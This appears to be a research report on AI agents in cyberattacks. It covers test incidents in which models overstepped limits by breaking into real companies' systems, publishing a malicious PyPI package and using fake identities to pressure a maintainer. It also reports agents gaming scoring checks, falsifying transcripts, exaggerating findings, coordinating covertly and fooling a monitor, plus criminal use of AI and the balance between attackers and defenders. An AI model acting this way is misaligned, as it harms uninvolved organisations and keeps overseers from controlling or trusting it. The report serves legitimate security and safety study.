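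AISI's time horizons allow a rough comparison between a larger budget and a better model. Twenty times as many tokens lengthened the tasks that models could complete by a factor of six or seven. With a fixed small budget, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 67 to 91 days. At that rate, an attacker who didn't pay for more tokens would have to wait about six to eight months for better models to provide a sixfold gain.

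More tokens help only models that can use them. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained stuck even with a budget of 100 million tokens, while the newer version of Mythos Preview usually finished with the same budget. Skill therefore explains most of the difference between old and new models in these tests and determines how much an attacker can gain from persistence. For a recent model, though, the budget matters so much that a short run is a poor measure of what the model can do.

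The evidence is least certain on how much agents gain from trying again after they fail. In AISI's large-budget studies, each model had only five or ten runs per task, too few to distinguish a success rate of a few per cent from zero. A fair test would give an older model hundreds of long runs at the tasks that only newer models have solved. If it eventually solved most of them, persistence would matter much more than these results suggest.

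## How AI agents broke into real systems during testing

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems while being tested by their developers. Nobody had chosen those organisations as targets or told the agents how to get in, so the incidents show what agents rely on when no person directs each step. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, which means entering someone else's system without permission, from breaking out of an environment that should have contained the agent. OpenAI's agents did both, while Anthropic's only had to break in because a set-up error had left them connected to the internet.

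### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's fuller assessment in September, this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

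All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks that Irregular had built. The instructions wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Four of the seven runs used Claude Opus 4.7. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, broke into its web application, downloaded users' records and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, the model described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

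An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down. It scanned about 9,000 other targets, tried to get into several and succeeded with one. Some time later it recognised that the system belonged to a real company and stopped.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another set-up error kept the command from working, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then moved on to another organisation's machine, where it found a password that gave it full control.

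Claude Mythos 5 caused what Anthropic considers the most worrying incident. Within its first 70 actions, it settled on a plan to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the session trying to open the accounts it needed, so it only published the package around action 1,400. Fifteen systems then installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely check new software. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into that company's database.

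Anthropic's July report on the first three incidents describes the methods as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and unprotected services, and says the models did not find or exploit any complex vulnerability. This is good evidence that known weaknesses can be enough to break into real systems. However, the internal research model did have to find one flaw for itself, a familiar type of programming flaw that it used in one company's application.

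The model attacked only a few of the 9,000 scanned targets and stopped after it recognised a real company. Its one break-in is therefore not a success rate for all 9,000, and many more of them may have been open to the same methods.

### Why the models kept going

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models had been told that everything was a simulation and said they believed it. In its September assessment, Anthropic gave less weight to what the models said and identified two faults in their behaviour. One is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The other is biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively to justify what they are doing.

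To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of a real system in the results of only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with an added reminder to stay within the task's limits. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction. If so, the persistence that helps an agent finish a long task also makes it harder to stop.

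The lack of any way to give up also seems to have mattered. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a new instruction that let the model end the task, without penalty, if a fault had made the task impossible. The model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Training may explain part of the difference between models. Anthropic had developed some impossible training tasks, and rewarded models for accepting that they couldn't complete them and stopping. It left these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, but now considers that decision a mistake.

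To compare more models, Anthropic simulated a CTF task that models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another organisation's system or planting malicious code.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
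| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

The two newest models in the table, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than the older Opus models. Mythos 5 looks like an exception, and the results do not show steady improvement. The rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

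### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. At the time, OpenAI was running the *ExploitGym* test on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

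From 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in supporting software to get from the test environment to the public internet. One agent then found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Agents combined exposed credentials like these with flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's systems, and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code in one small part of the platform to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

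The agents used known weaknesses as well as zero-days. On 19 July, in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents noticed that a machine had a recently published flaw. They obtained an existing exploit and adapted it to that machine, a change that a conventional scanner could not have made.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That is nearly 300 an hour, a pace that a small human team would struggle to keep up day and night.

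OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

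The message board made persistence far more effective, because every agent could build on what another had found. One agent found the first working credentials and posted them to the board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. Hundreds of agents then switched to the attack, and that afternoon a different agent ran its own code on the servers.

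Agents can be much more likely to complete an attack if they share their progress. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of working out any one step. If the agents work alone, the chance that any of them completes all five is about one in 14 million. If every agent can start from the furthest point that any of them has reached, and each gets one try at every step, the chance is over 99%. The agents still need enough skill to have some chance at each step.

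Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information.

OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the test online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. They expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the flags, so they did not simply submit them. They broke into another company to get around this check, which OpenAI did not use.

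### What OpenAI concluded about persistence

OpenAI's report concludes that persistence is valuable for complex work but can amplify misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The agents rarely gave up on an *ExploitGym* task, and the longer they worked, the more often they used methods that were not permitted.

Impossible or nearly impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

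OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. A longer run gives agents more opportunities to do so, so this does not prove that they become more reckless as they go on. Even if an agent had a constant 2% chance per hour of going outside its limits, the risk would rise from 2% in a one-hour run to 38% in a 24-hour run.

Training seems to have encouraged the behaviour. Some training tasks were faulty and could not be solved as intended, and the model was sometimes rewarded for breaking into the surrounding system instead. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

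### AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

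In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The attack relied on deceiving a person, so it didn't require a software flaw, known or new.

According to AISI, one cause was persistence, as the agent had a hard goal and kept looking for a way to reach it. In some runs, a set-up error also made the agent think that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed, so being blocked does not fully explain the behaviour.

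Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 did not complete the challenge in any of the runs where it engaged in unsanctioned behaviour. The reasons included human vigilance, the platform's defences and the agent running out of tokens. A larger token budget might therefore have led to more attempts, but not necessarily to success.

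### Agents on ordinary tasks

Most of these agents had instructions to attack something. There is less evidence about agents doing everyday work, but some of them also try to get round obstacles. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents doing routine jobs in a simulated company, such as researching documents and maintaining backups. Without being asked to hack, they found vulnerabilities, gave themselves extra access and disabled security tools. However, an agent could easily read its instructions as permission to do this, because they included a request to "creatively work around any obstacles", according to AI Productivity's *AI Agents Leaked Passwords and Disabled Antivirus Without Being Asked To*.

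*Door's Locked, Try the Window* measured the same tendency in eight programming tasks that included files the agent was not allowed to change. Claude Opus 4.6 got around the restriction in 100% of runs on one type of task and 40% on the other, and GPT-5.4 did so in 99% and 94%. Telling the agents not to edit the files did not reliably prevent this, but explicitly telling them to stop and report the problem did. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that a model gave up readily once it had an accepted way to do so.

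Such behaviour seems much rarer in real use, where most tasks are possible. The research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. In 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset, an agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. Transluce found no such cases in 3,671 of its own sessions. The agents that weakened monitoring or review were evading checks on their own work, which is far less serious than breaking into another organisation.

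Aleinikov (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website (2026)* that agents broke into three websites, including an Australian government service, and that OpenAI and Australia's prime minister confirmed this.

### Comparing the incidents

The table compares the incidents that began in security tests.

| Incident | Main way in | Depth or breadth | Length | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
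| Opus 4.7 | Basic techniques | Depth: one assigned target, then one real company | 10–34 hours per run | Company not known to have noticed |
| Internal research model | Basic techniques | Breadth: about 9,000 targets scanned | 10–34 hours | Company not known to have noticed |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Password in a file | Depth, then a search for other machines | 10–34 hours | Organisation not known to have noticed |
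| Mythos 5 | Malicious package and leaked credentials | Depth in preparation, then breadth: 15 systems installed the package | 10–34 hours | PyPI removed the package within an hour |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | New flaws and exposed credentials | Depth: about 700 agents on one company | About two and a half days | Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI made the connection |
| AISI | Deception, which failed | Mostly depth: one sustained effort | Within four days | A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic |

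The agents seem to have had less need for new flaws when they had more choice of target. The internal research model could attack any system it found, so it needed only one that was poorly protected. OpenAI's agents had to get through one particular barrier to reach the internet, and then sought information from one particular company. Persistence would not have got them through the barrier unless at least one of them could find a new flaw.

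The simple methods in Anthropic's incidents do not show that the models lacked skill. Mythos Preview could already find zero-days, and Anthropic considers the internal research model about as capable as the newer Mythos 5.

Most of the agents concentrated on their assigned target first and tried other targets when they made no progress. A human attacker with one assigned target might do the same, but would probably not spend 1,800 actions on it before switching. This behaviour can affect organisations unrelated to the original target, because an agent can reach them while looking for another way to finish its task.

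Quiet break-ins mostly went unnoticed. By the time Anthropic published its July report, it had made contact with two of the first three affected organisations. Neither had detected the intrusion, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April. Undetected intrusions like these would be missing from Verizon's and Mandiant's records. Hugging Face did notice its attack, but that one involved hundreds of agents at once. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged related activity on 27 June, but staff traced it to an *ExploitGym* test and let the test continue.

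### Why the incidents are hard to generalise from

There are few cases, and they share many features. All four of Anthropic's cases involved the same evaluation partner, and two of the main incidents happened during the same kind of test. The counts are also weak evidence of how often agents break into real systems, because most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts probably came from runs where the model could not reach one. AISI's 10 out of 122 is closer to a usable rate, but some of its agents had faulty instructions.

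The developers had also switched off safeguards that normally protect their products. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes both Anthropic and OpenAI saying this about AISI's tests. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during *ExploitGym* when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. These claims come from the companies themselves and don't cover models that people can download and run without safeguards.

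When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated everything as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The wider search for incidents did find this one again, but a similar error could have hidden others.

Wijk and colleagues could not read about 1,300 very long transcripts by hand in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They caught several errors in its work and expect others remain. Agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts.

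Outsiders can study only the incidents that companies disclose. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki in May and used it as a message board. The public didn't learn of this until around early September, though OpenAI had apparently known for months.

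## What human attackers have gained from AI agents

The agents in the test incidents attacked organisations that no person had chosen. Criminals and spies choose their victims, and since 2025 several companies have published accounts of such attackers using AI in their campaigns. AI can broaden these campaigns or provide skill that the attackers lack. An unskilled attacker can gain a lot of skill from a model even if it does nothing an experienced hacker would find hard.

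### Breadth against weak targets

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These firewalls control traffic into and out of an organisation's network.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the FortiGate software. The devices' management pages were open to the internet, their passwords were weak or reused, and logging in required only a password. The devices' settings files contained more passwords, which the attacker used to enter the networks behind the devices. At several organisations, the attacker copied the entire database of account passwords. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which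 is often a step towards ransomware.

Better defences usually stopped the campaign. According to the attacker's notes, attempts repeatedly failed because victims had installed fixes or closed services, or because a known flaw did not affect their version of the software. One note describes a victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When an exploit failed, the attacker could not repair it or think of a different approach, and moved on to easier targets.

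The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. In one case, the attacker gave a service a full description of a victim's internal network and asked for a plan to reach more of it. AI supplied the programming skill, but ordinary scripts did most of the repetitive work and let the attacker reach many targets, so this was only partly a campaign by agents.

AWS thinks a campaign of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. This claim is doubtful for the first step, since the Mirai malware got into hundreds of thousands of devices in 2016 by guessing passwords, without any AI. The claim is more convincing for the work inside the networks, where the attacker had to make sense of many different set-ups. AWS found so many custom tools that it would normally have suspected a well-funded development team.

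### How much people still did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes agents that worked much more independently. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it considers Chinese state-sponsored, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers persuaded Claude to take part by posing as employees of security companies who were testing defences.

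Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, then decided whether to exploit a flaw, use stolen passwords to go further, or take particular data. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes, about 3% to 4% of the total time, reviewing the results and approving the attack.

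This group was already well funded and professional, so it probably gained more labour than skill. Claude worked on several targets at once and mostly used freely available security tools, but it also found flaws in the targets' systems and wrote exploits for them. The one flaw Anthropic describes is a familiar type, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf.

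Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Heelan's condition that an agent needs a fast and accurate check applies here too. Software can test a password in a second, but checking whether a document is secret is much harder to automate.

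Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned how independently Claude had worked and criticised the lack of evidence. The report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could look for. Anthropic also writes that the pace, which reached several operations per second, "proves" that the AI worked autonomously, but an ordinary scanner can work at least that fast. Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do, so its estimate may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

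In a smaller campaign, a Chinese-speaking attacker used both an agent and conventional methods. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the files of the attacker, who had tried to break into more than 460 targets using published vulnerabilities. In a session on 7 May 2026, the attacker's agent, running on a DeepSeek model, downloaded a public exploit and searched for systems to use it on. It found one vulnerable system, but that system lacked a setting the exploit needed. The agent then chose another flaw by itself and failed again because the vulnerable systems it found required a login. The attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers by working manually with conventional scripts.

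The agent's results are hard to compare with the human's because they tried different flaws, and the agent's may have been harder to use. The agent also sampled only about 100 of the roughly 25,000 systems in China that seemed to run the second program, probably to save computing costs. If one in 1,000 of those systems had been vulnerable to the exploit, the full list would have contained about 25, but a sample of 100 would have missed them all 90% of the time. The agent may have failed as much because it tried too few systems as because it lacked skill. Unit 42 concludes that "the margin of failure was narrow", but the result fits equally well with there being almost no vulnerable systems to find.

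Three attacks on organisations in Japan show how widely the human share can vary. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports an analysis by TrendAI, the business-security division of Trend Micro:

- In October 2026 an attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source security-testing tool, to divide the work among 44 agents. They tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format.
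- A second attacker directed the work personally and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-making. During this 24-day campaign, the attacker stole land records, business records and email data after finding a mapping server that still had its default password.
- An experienced third attacker apparently used AI only to write tools and scripts. This attacker ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026, using published vulnerabilities and passwords left in settings files.

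TrendAI concludes that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". That description fits the second and third cases well, since both involved known weaknesses. The first case is good evidence of broad testing for weaknesses, but finding a weakness does not amount to breaking in.

### Known flaws and new exploits

In November 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on attackers' use of AI, described what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. The attackers connected several language models in a system that Google calls exploit_agent, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). When the makers of widely used software published a fix, the system compared the old code with the new, inferred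 the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it.

Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, notes that these flaws already had fixes. They were therefore not zero-days, and an organisation that installed each fix promptly was protected. Working out an attack from a fix takes skill, and exploit_agent could do it without waiting for someone to publish an exploit. Its ability to attack many sites depended on that skill, because each exploit it wrote could work on every site that had not yet installed the fix.

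Attackers might prefer turning security patches into exploits to looking for zero-days because a fix changes a limited amount of code, so a model has much less to examine (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). As recently as September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind. But it had seen agents break into a cloud system and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

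People still had to set up exploit_agent. Its settings file contains a comment in Russian with instructions to enter the access keys for the language models "right here, not in the chat". Google's phrase "without a human in the loop" therefore applies only to how the system ran once it was set up. Other attackers automated less. One used a multi-agent tool called CAIRN for some steps of an attack on the US aerospace sector, and another used a modified version of a similar tool to scan organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities.

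Many AI-written exploits do not work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. The number of exploits in circulation is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

AI may also help attackers reuse other people's zero-days, as WannaCry's makers did without AI. In late August, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software that were not yet public. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. AI seems to have shortened the time these later attackers needed to launch their campaign.

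The best evidence that criminals have gained more advanced skill is a zero-day exploit described in the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google believes criminals built it with AI, the first such case it had found. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google says its discovery may have prevented this. The case suggests that AI can help criminals with zero-days as well as known weaknesses, but it is one exploit, and it may never have harmed anyone.

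Zero-days have also become more common in attacks. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. The monthly figure was 11 earlier that year and averaged eight in 2025. Better models could explain the rise, since Mythos Preview and its successors are good at finding such flaws. But the count does not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people, and defenders with better tools may just be noticing more attacks.

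### How many victims, and how well defended

The campaign with the most confirmed victims per dollar began on 25 September 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that a hacker sent agents against more than 1,200 websites and left them to work alone for the next few weeks. The agents broke into about 100 companies, using about $5,000 worth of tokens from DeepSeek and Anthropic models. The success rate was about 8%, and the tokens cost roughly $4 per website, or $50 per break-in. Herley's argument that most targets aren't worth individual attention is much weaker at that price, although a hacker still has to turn access into money.

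| Campaign | Targets tried | Confirmed break-ins | What is known about the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | About 30 organisations | A handful | Some victims were major companies and government agencies |
| FortiGate | No figure | Over 600 devices | Weak or reused passwords, with no second check |
| Unit 42's attacker | Over 460 | Three organisations and 11 servers, all by hand | Published vulnerabilities left open |
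| CyberStrikeAI | At least 19 organisations | No figure | No details |
| exploit_agent | No figure | No figure | Sites had not installed published fixes |
| Campaign of September 2026 | Over 1,200 websites | About 100 companies | No details |

These numbers are not directly comparable. One organisation can own many FortiGate devices, and AWS found groups of devices that seemed to share an owner. The spies also had no reason to seek as many victims as possible, so their small number of break-ins is weak evidence of how many they could have achieved.

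The defences that investigators could describe were usually weak. The exploit_agent server held a script for removing rival attackers' backdoors, so its author evidently expected to find websites that others had already broken into.

A list of important victims is weak evidence that agents can defeat strong defences, because a large company can spend heavily on security and still have one neglected website. The victims do include some that should have been harder to attack. The September campaign reached the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, and Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes break-ins in which attackers used CAIRN.

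Criminals have also used agents for sustained attacks on single targets. In October 2026, the founder of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, said that an autonomous model had been attacking the company's systems continuously for 48 hours. According to OpenCode, the attackers got into accounts belonging to 1.4% of its users. The attack does not show whether a less persistent attacker would have failed.

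### Why careless attackers dominate the record

Investigators learned about most of these campaigns because the attackers had left their own files open to the internet. This happened in the FortiGate campaign, in Unit 42's case, in all three of TrendAI's cases and with exploit_agent. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself exposed the files when it started a file server that shared the attacker's entire home folder. Attackers who make such mistakes are probably less skilled than those who don't, so the published cases probably understate what the best attackers do with AI.

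Known cases could greatly underrepresent careful attackers. Suppose 100 careless groups and 20 careful ones use agents, and investigators discover 30% of the careless groups but only 5% of the careful ones. They would find 30 careless groups and one careful group, so careful groups would make up about 3% of known cases despite being 17% of the attackers. According to Google, fully autonomous tools also leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. An attacker who quietly uses AI for one difficult step may never appear in a report about AI.

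Each company also sees only part of the activity. Anthropic can observe how people use Claude but not how they use other models, and nobody may be watching when an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private machine. Safeguards may push attackers toward models that the company enforcing them cannot observe. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused prohibited requests and disabled an account probably linked to the attacker, whose agent ran on DeepSeek instead.

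Most of the companies that publish these reports have something to sell. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) says that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promotes Google's AI defence product. Unit 42's account ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products, and Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Given these interests, words like "unprecedented" warrant more distrust than the counts of victims. The FortiGate findings are more credible because AWS reports the attacker's failures in detail and recommends mostly basic precautions, though it also suggests some of its own products.

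The counts can still be wrong if they rely on what the agents recorded. An agent that falsely tells its operator it has found a working password leaves the same claim in the files that investigators later find. Confirmation from victims is therefore much stronger evidence than an attacker's logs, especially when agents wrote them.

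## Whether tireless search helps attackers more than defenders

Defenders can run the same models as attackers for just as long. Breunig therefore expects security to become a contest of spending, but a search does not benefit both sides equally.

An attacker needs only one opening and usually loses little from a failed try. A defender who finds a flaw gains nothing until someone writes a fix and users install it, which may take months or never happen. But defenders can search their software before they release it, and they have the source code and settings, which an attacker may have to guess. One fix protects everyone who installs it, and defenders may notice an attacker who makes many tries on live systems.

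### Whether vulnerabilities run out

The balance depends partly on whether a program has few enough vulnerabilities for defenders to find nearly all of them. Schneier (2014) raised this question in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, while discussing whether the US government should report the zero-days it finds or keep them for attacks. If vulnerabilities are sparse, each fix removes a meaningful share of an attacker's options, but if they are plentiful, the US and China will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the US finds hardly hinders China. The security researcher Dan Geer had proposed that the government buy up vulnerabilities and fix them all, which could work only if they are sparse.

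Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any particular flaw in a program. The table shows the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that is still open.

| Chance that defenders have fixed a given flaw | Program with 6 flaws | Program with 600 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 6% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 45% |

Every improvement in the defenders' search makes a program with six flaws safer, but a program with 600 flaws gets almost no safer until the defenders have fixed nearly all of them.

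The table assumes that what defenders find is independent of what attackers find. Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but still favoured fixing most of them, because some are easier to find than others and different people tend to find the same easy ones. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Such overlap may be unusual, since The Cipher Brief reports a RAND estimate that outsiders discovered only 5.7% of zero-days within a year.

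A reader commenting on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) pointed out that the overlap between the flaws attackers find and those defenders find can matter more than the total number. Fixing flaws helps if both sides find exactly the same ones, even when there are thousands, but not if attackers find only the ones defenders miss, even when there are few.

AI agents probably increase the overlap, because both sides can use the same models. Suppose a defender runs a model on some code before the attacker does, makes *r* times as many runs, and fixes everything the model finds. If the attacker's runs would all miss a particular flaw with probability *u*, the defender's runs all miss it with probability *u*^*r*. The chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed is then

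*u*^*r* · (1 − *u*).

The chance that an attacker finds a given flaw that the defender missed is at most 25% if both sides make the same number of runs, and at most 3.5% if the defender makes ten times as many. The defender has usually fixed the easy flaws already, and neither side is likely to find the very hard ones. But if a program has 200 flaws near the 3.5% maximum, the attacker would still find about seven that the defender missed. A head start therefore helps the defender much more when flaws are sparse, and it may help little against an attacker with a better model.

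### Evidence from OpenBSD

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that the data could not rule out that people find flaws in any given piece of software at a constant rate. If the rate stays the same for years, their work has barely reduced the number of flaws left.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested whether software becomes more secure with age. They studied OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority, and traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that about two-thirds of the older flaws had been found. The supply shrank slowly, since finding half of the flaws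 eventually reported took more than two and a half years.

The number of reports could also have fallen because fewer people were looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no data on effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people making security fixes in Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Still, Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended Ozment and Schechter's study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable with time. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code, so new versions can add vulnerabilities to replace those already fixed.

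An estimate of how many flaws remain covers only flaws people could find with the methods of the time. The 27-year-old bug that Claude Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, and stayed there for two more decades. A better model can therefore find many more flaws in software that seemed to have few left. That helps whichever side uses the model first, until defenders have searched with it and fixed what they found.

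### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a US military research agency, tested how much of this work machines could do alone. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of these (86%) and fixed 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and fixed 25%. The finalists' systems submitted fixes in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams provided 11 fixes for real flaws.

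DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task, but according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could mean fixing a flaw, demonstrating one, or correctly judging a bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they fixed. A single system would probably cost less per fix, because the teams often worked on the same flaws. Language models accounted for $82,000 of the total, and other computing for the rest.

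*SoK* (2026), a detailed study of the final, found that stability and accuracy decided the contest, rather than persistence. One system produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of the same flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and the third-placed team would have come second without its penalties for inaccurate submissions.

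The contest organisers gave the teams programs for feeding test inputs to the software, which made searching and checking easier. Fixes also did not have to win a maintainer's approval or reach users. DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### What happened to the flaws Anthropic's models found

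Project Glasswing gave defenders a useful head start. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks. Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself, and its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows the results up to 2 November, including flaws that its other models found.

| Stage | Number |
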